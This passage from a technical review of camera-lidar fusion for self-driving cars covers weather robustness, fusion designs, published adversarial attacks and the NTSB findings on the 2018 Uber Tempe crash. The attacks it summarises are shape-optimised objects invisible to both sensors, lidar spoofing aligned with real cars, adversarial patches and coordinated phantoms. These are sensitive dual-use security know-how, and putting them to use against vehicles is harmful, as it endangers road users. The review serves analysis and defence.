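Adding the cameras raised the score by about 4 points when the lidar was intact and 16 when it had lost 90% of its returns. In one scene, the two sensors together found an object that the thinned lidar alone didn't detect until five samples later, when the car was closer. nuScenes has two labelled samples a second, so the delay was about two and a half seconds, during which a car at 30 km/h travels 21 metres.

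In *MultiCorrupt*, Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested five detectors on a wider range of accidental faults, each at three levels of severity. The table shows what share of its normal NDS each detector kept, averaged over the three levels. The designers of the CMT detector randomly left out a sensor during training.

| Simulated fault | Range of severity | BEVFusion | CMT |
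|---|---|---|---|
| Missing camera images | 20% to 60% | 97% | 97% |
| Random loss of lidar points | 70% to 90% | 87% | 93% |
| Fewer lidar beams | 16 to 4 of 32 | 68% | 79% |
| Sensors misaligned | by 1° to 3°, in 20% to 60% of data | 71% | 81% |
| Sensor data frozen in time | 20% to 60% | 74% | 79% |
| Fog, both sensors | visibility 300 to 50 m | 75% | 81% |
| Snow, both sensors | 5 to 70 mm an hour | 77% | 83% |

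BEVFusion coped much better with missing images than with misaligned ones. The misalignment affected only 40% of the data on average, so the score on the affected frames probably fell by much more than the 29% average. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to the fixed projection early in the system.

The lidar results also show that the pattern of loss matters. Removing beams deletes roughly half to seven-eighths of the points, somewhat less on average than random deletion, but it lowered BEVFusion's score far more. Random deletion leaves a few points on most objects, whereas removing beams leaves gaps wide enough to contain a whole pedestrian. Kumar and colleagues' figures work out to 89% of the normal NDS at the same levels of random loss, close to the 87% here. Both random-loss results may therefore underestimate the effect of weather that removes points from whole regions,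 such as everything beyond a certain distance.

### Why a fused detector can do worse than one sensor

In Kumar and colleagues' tests, when one sensor was damaged, BEVFusion always did better with both sensors than with the undamaged one alone, but this isn't true of every detector or fault.

Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022) developed a separate system that is also called *BEVFusion*. One configuration scored an mAP of 22.7 with cameras alone, 64.9 with lidar alone and 67.9 with both. Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues later tested what appears to be the same configuration, since its normal score is identical, in *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025). Under simulated lidar faults, its mAP fell to between 41.5 and 50.3 in three cases and to 12.4 in the worst, which is lower than the camera-only version's 22.7.

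A missing lidar return is weaker evidence that a spot is empty in fog than in clear air. Suppose a camera image puts the odds of a pedestrian at a certain spot at 4:1, but the lidar gets no return from there. In clear air, the lidar might miss 2% of pedestrians at that distance and register nothing at 98% of empty spots. The likelihood ratio of the missing return is then 0.02/0.98, and the odds fall to about 1:12. In fog, the lidar might miss 80% of pedestrians. The ratio becomes 0.80/0.98, and the odds should stay above 3:1.

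A network trained in clear weather has learned something like the first ratio, and it applies that ratio in fog too, because nothing in its input distinguishes an empty road from a lidar that has stopped working. It therefore rejects a pedestrian that the camera detected. The better a sensor performed in training, the more its failure to detect an object counts against the other sensor's detection. This fits the finding that BEVFusion's performance drops more with a bad lidar than with a bad camera.

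Some designs depend even more on lidar. Liang and colleagues note that many fusion methods use lidar points to select which parts of the image to examine. If the lidar returns no points from an object, these systems never use the image of it. TransFusion, which picks its candidate objects from lidar data alone, kept only 63% of its NDS when Beemelmanns and colleagues removed lidar beams, but darkness had almost no effect on it.

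Adding a camera with a degraded image can also make detection worse than using lidar and radar alone. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026, *RAF*) added a camera to 3D-LRF, a detector that uses lidar and radar, and tested it on real recordings in which snow, rain or fog covered the whole image. The average precision for cars fell from 38.8 without the camera to 30.8 or 25.4 with it, depending on how they trained the system. The network hadn't learned to ignore such images, even though the training recordings also included bad weather.

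### Leaving out sensors during training

One remedy is to remove sensor data at random during training. A network that sometimes receives only camera images learns not to rely entirely on lidar or treat missing lidar data as proof that the road is empty.

CMT's designers removed whole sensors in this way. In the *MultiCorrupt* tests, CMT kept an average of 86.5% of its normal NDS over ten kinds of fault, compared with 83.0% for BEVFusion. Its advantage was largest when lidar beams were missing or the sensors were misaligned. However, CMT also aligns the sensors differently, and Beemelmanns and colleagues say the benefit of the training needs further study on other designs.

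Liang and colleagues simulated a smaller fault, in which some objects reflect too little laser light, by deleting the lidar points inside each object's box with a probability of one half. Under these conditions, their system beat earlier fusion methods by 15.7 to 28.9 points of mAP. Part of the gain must come from the system's design, because its camera network doesn't need lidar points to select image features.

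This kind of training prepares a network for missing data more than for misleading data. An image taken through raindrops still contains features, but some of them are wrong. In later tests with simulated rain, CMT scored 62.6 mAP and BEVFusion scored 66.1, although CMT did better in clear conditions.

### Weighting the camera by its reliability

Another approach is to estimate how much to trust each input. Some earlier methods gave each sensor a single weight, but snow on a lens often covers only part of the picture. RAF (reliability-aware fusion) estimates a weight for each position in the image.

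Park and colleagues had no labels showing which parts of an image were unreliable, so they derived these labels from the other sensors. They sorted the 58 recordings in K-Radar, a dataset of camera, lidar and radar data that includes real bad weather, into 21 with clear images, 28 with partly obscured images and 9 with fully obscured images. They then projected lidar and radar features onto the image and trained a comparison to rate these features as similar to the camera features in clear images and dissimilar in fully obscured ones. In partly obscured images, the trained comparison gave high similarity where the camera had a clear view and low similarity where something covered the lens.

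A small network then learned to predict these scores from the camera features alone. Its output, R, ranges from 0 (unreliable) to 1 (reliable). The system multiplies the camera features by 0.2 + 0.8R before projecting them onto the overhead map, so features from a completely unreliable region keep only a fifth of their strength.

Park and colleagues added this method to 3D-LRF and to L4DR, another detector that uses lidar and radar. The table gives average precision for cars. A detection counts if its box overlaps the real one enough. The rows with an unweighted camera come from the training method closest to RAF's.

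| Detector | Clear image | Partly obscured | Fully obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR with camera | 80.2 | 78.1 | 55.6 |
| L4DR with camera and RAF | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF with camera | 70.4 | 65.5 | 30.8 |
| 3D-LRF with camera and RAF | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

RAF kept the benefit of the camera in clear images and almost eliminated the harm in fully obscured ones. Its largest gain over an unweighted camera was in partly obscured images, where the system could use the parts that were still visible. In heavy snow, the score for L4DR rose from 53.8 without a camera to 60.4 with RAF.

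The weights improved L4DR's overall score only when the network learned them with the labels. The score rose from 78.6 to 80.2 with the labels, but fell to 76.4 when Park and colleagues trained the weights only on detection errors. It reached 82.0 when they also allowed for calibration errors by comparing each lidar and radar feature with a small window of image positions and keeping the best match.

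These results cover only one class, sedans. RAF also estimates only the camera's reliability, so it can't detect when the lidar or radar has become unreliable. When the image is useless, RAF can at best match the performance of lidar and radar without the camera.

### Choosing a sensor for each object

The detector in *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) has three branches, which use only the cameras, only the lidar, or both. A router selects a branch for each possible object, because a distant pedestrian may be visible in the image but have few lidar points, while the lidar may locate a nearby car better.

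The router uses a summary of conditions in the whole scene and the camera and lidar features close to the object. The system learns to produce the summary during training by matching its sensor data to short written descriptions of those conditions. Zhao and colleagues trained the router by degrading or removing one sensor and teaching the router to select the other. In clear scenes, it sent most objects to the branch that uses both sensors. It sent most objects to the camera branch when the lidar failed and to the lidar branch when the cameras failed.

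Zhao and colleagues compared detectors under simulated weather on nuScenes, by mAP:

| Detector | Sensors | Clear | Snow | Rain | Fog | Strong sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | cameras | 34.7 | 5.1 | 20.4 | 27.9 | 34.7 |
| CenterPoint | lidar | 59.3 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 | 54.2 |
| FUTR3D | both | 64.2 | 52.7 | 58.4 | 53.2 | 57.7 |
| BEVFusion | both | 68.5 | 62.8 | 66.1 | 54.1 | 64.4 |
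| CMT | both | 70.3 | 63.5 | 62.6 | 61.4 | 66.3 |
| SARFusion | both | 71.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 69.2 | 68.3 |

SARFusion scored best in every condition, with its largest lead in fog. FUTR3D is another example of harmful fusion, since it beat the lidar-only CenterPoint in clear conditions but scored lower than CenterPoint in snow.

It is less certain that routing produced SARFusion's gain in fog. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of each component only on the standard validation set, where the router and scene summary together raised mAP from 70.7 for a single combined branch to 71.1. Three branches without a router scored only 52.4. SARFusion scored 69.2 in fog, higher than any lidar-only detector in their comparison scored in clear conditions, so the branch that uses both sensors probably still accounted for much of its performance. Training with degraded sensors may explain part of its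 advantage over BEVFusion, whose designers didn't train it that way.

Routing also removes a possible cross-check. Only the selected branch classifies each object, so if the router selects a poor one, no other branch can correct its errors.

### Weather that degrades several sensors

Combining sensors helps least in weather that affects all of them. In Zhao and colleagues' table, simulated snow reduced the camera-only detector's mAP by about 85% but the lidar-only detector's by only 6%. Simulated fog reduced them by 20% and 26%, respectively. BEVFusion, which combines both sensors, lost 8% in snow, which mainly affected the camera, and 21% in fog, which affected both.

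Severe weather can weaken even radar, the sensor usually relied on in fog. Park and colleagues report that both lidar and radar return fewer points from objects in such weather, and the same snow can cover the camera lens, so heavy snow could cause all three sensors to fail together. Lidar still helped under these conditions. When Park and colleagues added it to CRN, a detector that uses cameras and radar, the overall score on K-Radar rose from 41.5 to 66.4, a result that bears on the dispute over whether road vehicles need lidar.

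Most of these experiments use simulated weather because real examples are scarce. About 19% of the labelled nuScenes samples were recorded in rain, but Kumar and colleagues found too few cases of severe rain, fog or dirty lenses for a controlled test. Simulation lets researchers change the weather while keeping the scene the same. It can also keep the data from different sensors consistent, as in *MultiCorrupt*, where the simulated fog in the images matches the fog in the lidar data.

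The simulation's realism can be roughly checked against the real rain in nuScenes. For lidar, the two agree fairly well. Liu and colleagues report that CenterPoint scored 3.7 points lower in rainy scenes than in sunny ones, and it lost 3.2 points in Zhao and colleagues' simulated rain. For cameras, simulated rain reduced DETR3D's score from 34.7 to 20.4, but another camera-only detector scored slightly higher in real rainy scenes than in sunny ones, 33.7 compared with 32.9. The simulation may be too harsh on cameras, or the rain in nuScenes may have been too light to spoil many images.

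Real recordings have the opposite problem, because the traffic and surroundings change along with the weather. On K-Radar, L4DR with lidar and radar scored 89.7 in fog and 76.8 in normal weather. Fog can't have improved the sensors, so the foggy recordings were presumably easier in other ways. Similarly, CenterPoint's mAP on nuScenes was 62.8 by day and 35.4 at night, although lidar supplies its own light. Such recordings can show which of two detectors performs better on the same foggy road, but not how much of either detector's error the fog caused.

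## Physical objects and spoofed signals that deceive fused camera and lidar

Unlike fog or dirt, an attacker can search for inputs that make the sensors fail together. Engineers have often treated fusion as a defence against such attacks, assuming that nobody can fool every sensor at once. If one sensor still works, some way of combining the data should reveal the deception. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*.

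The number of sensors an attacker has to fool depends on the rule for combining their detections. If a detection by either sensor is enough, the attacker must fool both to hide a real object but only one to create a false object. Requiring both sensors to agree reverses this. Feature-level fusion has no such explicit rule, so researchers have to find its weak points by experiment.

### One shape that misleads both sensors

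An adversarial object is a physical object shaped or coloured so that a recognition system misreads or overlooks it. Early adversarial objects usually worked against only one sensor. For example, a sticker on a road sign changes the camera image but hardly affects the lidar points. Cao and colleagues instead altered an object's shape, because a small change to its surface affects both where the laser pulses land and how it looks to the camera.

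Cao and colleagues started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and simulated how it would appear to each sensor. An optimisation program then adjusted the object's surface in small steps to lower the chance that either detection network would find it. This required full knowledge of the networks, which they took from two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware.AI. Both systems used decision-level fusion with fixed rules.

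Cao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the camera network and the lidar network both missed the object, so no rule for combining their results could have recovered it. They used 100 scenes from KITTI, a dataset of camera and lidar recordings made on real roads. In each scene, the software could detect the ordinary version of the object. They inserted the altered version 7 metres ahead of the car, roughly the braking distance at 25 mph.

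The altered cone and a similarly altered bench went undetected by both networks in all 100 scenes. A toy car large enough for a child to sit in went undetected in 91% to 97% of scenes, depending on the pair of camera and lidar networks. The most resistant pair came from Apollo 5.5, the latest version at the time. A toy car designed for one pair of networks still went undetected by another pair about 75% of the time on average, so an attacker might not need the exact software in the target car.

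The designed shape was a common cause that made both the camera and the lidar miss the cone. Random deformation of about the same size was far less effective. Cao and colleagues shifted the cone's surface points at random by an average of 3.35 centimetres, slightly more than the 3.28 centimetres in the designed version, and only 8% of the resulting cones escaped detection. Tests with randomly deformed cones would therefore have greatly underestimated the danger from a deliberately shaped one.

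### Printed objects and simulated crashes

These results came from objects added to recordings by computer. To test a real object, Cao and colleagues printed a 75-centimetre cube with an altered surface and drove around it in a vehicle with a lidar. Apollo's older lidar network detected an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99 frames, but the altered cube in one of 108. The researchers later lost access to the vehicle, so this test didn't include a camera.

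The researchers tested both sensors together only in miniature, with a small printed cone on a paper road in front of a phone camera and a real lidar. Apollo 5.5 detected an ordinary cone at 19 of 20 positions, but its camera and lidar networks both missed the altered cone at 18 of the same 20. With the older lidar network, which the altered cone wasn't designed to fool, the software missed that cone at 17 positions, although it also missed the ordinary cone at four.

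Finally, they placed the altered cone in a driving simulator, where Apollo 5.0 controlled a car at 30 km/h. The car hit the cone in all 100 runs but stopped for an ordinary cone every time. Both networks missed the altered cone in every frame, so the error could last through an entire approach. The simulation can't show whether a printed cone would work as consistently on a real road, with changing light and a moving car.

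### Adding radar

Cao and colleagues suggested adding radar, or more cameras and lidars at different positions, to make such attacks harder. They didn't test this, and they warned that an object's shape could also affect its radar echo.

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, later attacked camera, lidar and radar with a single type of object. According to the abstract, quoted in Robophilosophy's *Malicious Attacks Against Autonomous Vehicles*, two small objects continuously hid a vehicle from the perception system of a real-world test vehicle. This is evidence that adding a third type of sensor doesn't by itself prevent a common-cause failure. Radar may still add some protection, but testing that would require comparing the same attack with and without radar.

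### False lidar points in line with a real car

Lidar spoofing sends a lidar false return signals so that it records points where there is no object. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) investigated whether this could deceive fusion while the camera worked normally. They tested three detection algorithms that used only lidar and five that combined it with a camera, and assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the software.

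Fusion worked well against false lidar points placed without regard to the camera image. Three of the fusion algorithms generally reported the false object less than 5% of the time, because the image showed nothing there. A fourth, EPNet, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

The results changed when Hallyburton and colleagues placed the false lidar points directly in front of or behind a real car, as seen from the vehicle under attack. Because a single camera doesn't measure distance, a car in the image can match lidar points at many distances along the same line of sight. The software can therefore treat the real car in the image as confirmation of the false one.

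The two sensors were redundant for deciding whether there was a car in that direction, but not for deciding how far away it was. The camera image is almost as probable if the car is 32 metres away as if it is 25 metres away, so it adds little evidence for either distance. Only the lidar measured distance accurately, and it was the sensor under attack.

In one example, a real car 25 metres away produced 238 lidar points. Hallyburton and colleagues added 20 randomly scattered points about 7 metres behind it, and a fusion algorithm called Frustum PointNet placed the car there instead. The algorithm allows only one object for each camera detection, so it no longer detected the car at its real position.

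They ran more than 75 million simulated attacks on seven of the algorithms. For nearly every car between 15 and 40 metres away, they found a set of false points that produced a false detection. At 35 metres, they could also make about half of the real cars disappear from the results of every algorithm except EPNet. A car counted as vulnerable if any tested combination of number and distance of points worked, so these figures are higher than the success rate of a single attempt.

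The eighth algorithm was part of Apollo, which Hallyburton and colleagues tested by adding false points to recordings from a simulator. Apollo braked and stopped in the middle of its lane. In a physical test, a spoofer placed points behind a car and moved them closer or farther away, but the spoofer and the lidar both stayed still. The researchers acknowledge that a serious attack would need to keep aiming at a moving vehicle, which they hadn't demonstrated.

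### A printed patch that misleads the camera

In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested whether an attack on the camera alone could defeat fusion, even though lidar usually contributes more to 3D detection. They attacked six camera-lidar detectors, including both systems named BEVFusion, with printed patterns called adversarial patches. They designed the patches with full knowledge of each detector and left the lidar data unchanged.

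They tested a patch on the road in front of a stationary car and, separately, a patch on the back of a vehicle ahead. The table shows mAP for all objects in the road test and the detector's average confidence (0 to 1) in the target vehicle in the vehicle test.

| Detector | mAP, no patch | mAP, patch on road | Confidence, no patch | Confidence, patch on vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (Liang and colleagues) | 82.4 | 35.3 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
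| BEVFusion (Liu and colleagues) | 88.6 | 55.3 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| TransFusion | 75.8 | 75.9 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| DeepInteraction | 80.7 | 80.8 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| UVTR | 85.0 | 86.2 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| PointAugmenting | 72.4 | 71.6 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| BEVFormer, cameras only | 51.9 | 51.4 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

The patch on the vehicle worked against every detector. Fusion reduced the drop in confidence scores only slightly, from 90% for the camera-only detector to an average of 79% for the six that also used lidar. Even TransFusion, which picks its candidate objects from lidar data, had its score for the vehicle fall almost to zero.

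Cheng and colleagues explain that the distorted camera features corrupt the combined features, even though the camera is the less important input. The shared network has no separate lidar result to fall back on. A decision-level system that accepts a detection from either sensor should resist this attack, because a flat patch hardly changes the lidar points.

Only the two BEVFusion systems were vulnerable to the patch on the road. Both processed images with a transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of a picture, so a pattern on the road could affect how they interpreted a nearby pedestrian. When Cheng and colleagues retrained one of them with a convolutional image network, which concentrates on smaller areas, the sensitive regions of the image were mostly limited to the objects. This change should reduce the danger from patches on the road, but not from patches on objects, which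 also fooled detectors with convolutional networks.

The road patch worked only at short range. In a test of one BEVFusion system, a larger patch reduced mAP by 59% at 9 metres but by only 0.3% at 10 metres. An approaching car could therefore detect pedestrians before the patch took effect. The danger is greater for a car already waiting at a junction, the situation Cheng and colleagues used in their main test.

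They also printed a patch and photographed three people near it on a closed road. They put the photographs into nuScenes recordings, lining the people up with pedestrians in the original lidar data. The detector's average confidence in the pedestrians fell from 0.67 to 0.22. The patch therefore still worked after being printed and photographed, but the camera and lidar data came from different scenes.

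### Defences and their measured effect

Some defences are meant to make the detection networks less sensitive to small changes, while others check for signs that a detected object is false. The table shows the share of attacks that still succeeded against each defence. Cao and colleagues measured this for shaped objects, and Hallyburton and colleagues measured it for spoofed lidar points in line with a real car.

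| Defence | Attack | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing the sensor data | Shaped cone | 66% |
| Adding adversarial objects to the camera network's training data | Shaped bench | 69% |
| CARLO | False lidar points, four fusion algorithms | 99.8% to 100% |
| ShadowCatcher | False lidar points, four fusion algorithms | 58% to 91% |

Smoothing removes some of the fine detail that the shaped cone depends on, and at the best setting it didn't reduce detection of ordinary cones. Cao and colleagues note that attackers have defeated this kind of defence elsewhere by including the smoothing in their optimisation. An attacker who knows about the defence can look for a shape that still works after smoothing.

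Retraining helped about as much, even though Cao and colleagues could retrain only the camera network. Baidu hadn't released the training data for Apollo's lidar network. They also tried adversarial training, in which the network learns from new attacks created against it during training. They used a simplified version to save computing time, and 95% of attacks still succeeded. They suspected that this version produced attacks too weak for the network to learn from, so the result is only weak evidence against adversarial training in general.

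CARLO checks whether laser pulses appear to pass through a detected object. A solid car should block them, so many points behind it suggest the car is fake. The check failed against spoofed points behind a real car, because the real car already blocked most of the pulses that would have exposed them.

An attacker who knows about the CARLO defence can use it to hide real objects. Hallyburton and colleagues simulated false points behind a real car, so that the laser pulses seemed to have passed through it. CARLO then rejected the car in more than 40% of attempts at a distance of 50 metres.

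ShadowCatcher instead checks for the empty region, or shadow, that a solid object leaves behind it in the lidar data. It stopped more attacks than CARLO, but it also rejected 64% to 97% of the real objects that the fusion algorithms detected, which would make it unusable on a road. Hallyburton and colleagues had to rebuild the method without its original code. They attribute part of its poor performance to using the detectors' estimated object positions, whereas the original tests used the true positions.

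### Checking that the sensors agree

A more direct use of redundancy is to compare the camera and lidar data and reject objects on which they disagree. A defence called LIFE does this in several ways, including matching the objects each sensor detects and checking whether points located by a pair of cameras also appear in the lidar data. Its developers showed that it could detect false lidar points that didn't match the image.

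Hallyburton and colleagues argue that LIFE would miss false points in line with a real car, because its checks either compare the two sensors in a flat image or measure distance at too few places. They didn't test LIFE against their attack, but they cite its developers' warning that it can't detect most false points behind or very near a real object.

An attacker can also create matching evidence in both sensors. Khan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated a false object in the camera image and a cluster of lidar points at the same position. Across 400 KITTI scenes, the attack fooled a fusion detector 85.5% of the time. It removes one of the main restrictions on the earlier lidar attack, which needed a real car in line with the false points.

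A check for disagreement has little to detect when the false camera and lidar data match, just as the two frozen vanes on the Airbus agreed on the wrong angle. But Khan added the false image and lidar points directly to the recordings, without building equipment to produce them. The 85.5% therefore measures how the detector responds to perfectly coordinated false data. It does not measure how often an attacker could produce such data on a road, where two separate signals would have to stay aligned in position and time.

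### Tracking objects over time

Driving software also compares each detection with earlier ones. A tracker predicts where an object should be next and rejects a detection too far from that position. Tracking can remove a false object that appears in only one frame and keep a real object in memory when the detector briefly misses it.

Hallyburton and colleagues tested whether an attacker could move false points gradually enough for such a tracker to accept them. In a simulated attack at a junction, they created ten false positions over two seconds, and the tracker accepted eight. It then predicted that a stationary vehicle would hit the car in just over a second. Such a prediction could make the car brake or swerve.

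In another simulation, the tracker was already following a real car on a motorway with high confidence. Five false positions over one second made the car appear to accelerate away, which could cause adaptive cruise control to speed up and close the gap. An attacker must therefore keep the false movement plausible for a second or two to deceive the tracker, but the tracker can then prolong the attack's effect by predicting that the movement will continue.

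### From the laboratory to a production car

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception, published between 2019 and 2025. Most used existing recordings or simulations, and only some included physical tests. Only six attacked the fusion stage, and 16 proposed defences for several sensors. Many also recommended fusion as a defence without testing it against the attack they had found. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, also lists the fragility of fused perception as a neglected problem.

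The measured success rates apply to the software versions tested. Cao and colleagues didn't test networks that combine the sensors' features, and Cheng and colleagues tested detectors that open-source production systems hadn't yet adopted. Neither group tried its attack on a complete self-driving car, because of the cost and danger. A newer detector might resist an existing patch or cone, but an attacker with access to that detector could design another one to fool it.

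A production car may also have a separate automatic emergency brake that uses radar or ultrasound. Cao and colleagues argue that a crash would still be possible, because such brakes often fail to prevent collisions and a sudden stop can cause the vehicle behind to hit the car. Their simulated collision rate of 100% reflects failures of Apollo's main perception system, and a working emergency brake could prevent some of those crashes.

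## The 2018 Tempe collision: detected by the sensors, misclassified by the software

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody had tampered with the sensors, and none reported a fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It found that radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres from the car. The software tracked her until impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross.

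The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software combined data from all three sensor types to classify each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. The software gave some tracking methods priority over others and favoured more recent detections.

### The last six seconds

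It was shortly before 10 p.m., and the road was dry and lit by street lamps. The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand of two through lanes. Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right, where there was no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
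| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Every classification after the first came from lidar. The NTSB states in its analysis that lidar, radar and cameras all detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact, but its timeline puts the first lidar detection at 5.2 seconds and lists no classification from a camera. Herzberg is visible in the forward camera recordings only from about two seconds before impact, so the cameras probably contributed little. Some later accounts, including *Savvy* (2024), still give older figures of 6 seconds for the first detection and 1.3 seconds for the decision that the car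 had to brake.

### How each change of class erased her movement

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was already in the car's way. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path.

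At 4.2 seconds before impact, the software reclassified Herzberg from "other" to "vehicle" and discarded the history of her positions. Without that history, it predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds it had some new positions and predicted that the supposed vehicle would drive along the left lane. It then reclassified her several times in about a second, discarding the history each time.

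The pedestrian's earlier positions would have indicated that she was heading towards the car's lane. She was about 3 metres from the median when radar detected her. By 3.9 seconds before impact, she had moved about 3 metres further and had just entered the left lane. At that pace, she would have crossed the 4.1-metre lane and entered the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before impact, and the software did find her partly in the car's path at 1.5 seconds. At 3.9 seconds, the car was still 74 metres from the point of impact and needed roughly 42 metres to stop within the software's braking limits.

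The missing history also led to a dangerous plan. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software treated Herzberg as stationary and planned to steer to the right of her, the direction in which she was walking. By 1.2 seconds, that manoeuvre was no longer possible. The software then detected an emergency, but only because she was already in the car's path.

Classifying her correctly once would not have been enough either. The software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing from a person's measured velocity, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. Uber knew about this hazard, since it trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

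The NTSB gives the discarded track history as one of three reasons for the wrong predictions, along with the misclassification and the missing crossing goal, and doesn't name any of them as the probable cause of the crash. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) overstates the board's findings when it says the board found that clearing the history ultimately caused the collision.

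### Why more sensors would not have removed the fault

Radar and lidar rely on different physical effects, and both detected Herzberg in time. But one tracker processed the detections from both, and its design affected the data from every sensor.

If two independent sensors each miss 1% of pedestrians, and the tracker mishandles 0.5% of those they detect, the system fails for about 0.51% of pedestrians. Adding a third sensor of the same quality lowers the figure only to 0.50%, because nearly all the remaining failures come from the tracker.

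In Tempe, radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and estimated her speed. Lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, but this interrupted the track because the software treated her as a new object, with no history and no measurable velocity. An extra sensor could have helped if it had led the software to classify her consistently as a pedestrian. But it could also have added another conflicting classification, and each change would have discarded her history again.

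### Keeping the track when the class changes

A tracker can follow an object's movement without knowing what the object is. *Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) notes that some trackers link detections only within one class, so a classification error can easily interrupt the track. It proposes linking detections regardless of class, then assigning the object its most frequent classification. This method would still have misclassified Herzberg, because Uber's software never classified her as a pedestrian, but an unbroken track would have shown her moving steadily across the road.

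Changes in the class that software assigns to an object are hard to eliminate. In *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025), a tracker classified 47 of 48 road users correctly for most of their time in view. It classified the other, a cyclist heading straight for the lidar, as a pedestrian. An object's class could also change while the software was estimating its size. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) suggests making consistency a testable requirement, such as classifying an object correctly in at least four of every five frames. Developers could then check recorded drives for this kind of failure before it contributes to a crash.

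An object's history is useful only while the object keeps moving in much the same way. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) describes a driverless car that tracked a pedestrian until another vehicle struck her. The car did not track her consistently again before it also hit her.

### The delay before emergency braking

Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s², about 0.7 g, and could increase the braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the car gave no warning when it began. Uber told investigators that it feared violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The delay reduced that risk but slowed the response to real hazards.

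When a collision was still likely after the delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking harder would have reduced the force of the impact.

The delay began 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit her at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

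Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved her. By a rough calculation, braking within the software's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have slowed the car only to about 35 mph. Uber later let the braking increase four times as fast, which would have slowed the car to about 23 mph. The software lost more time through its wrong predictions than through the delay, since it could have stopped the car within its limits until a little over two seconds before impact.

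### The Volvo braking system that Uber switched off

The XC90 came with Volvo's collision-avoidance system, City Safety, which could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians and cyclists. City Safety used Volvo's radar, camera and software, so the fault in Uber's tracker could not have affected it. However, Uber's system deactivated City Safety whenever the car drove itself.

The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. These were real engineering problems, but the NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of redundancy without replacing all of its capabilities.

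After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, with different speeds and angles. With no response from the driver, City Safety would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The simulated car avoided her in 17 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo was testing its own product, and it assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The simulated system detected her at 50 metres, about half a second before she becomes visible in Uber's camera recordings. City Safety was also near its design limit, since it handled pedestrians only at car speeds up to 43 mph, almost exactly the car's speed when the simulated braking began. It could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian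 or 30 mph for a cyclist.

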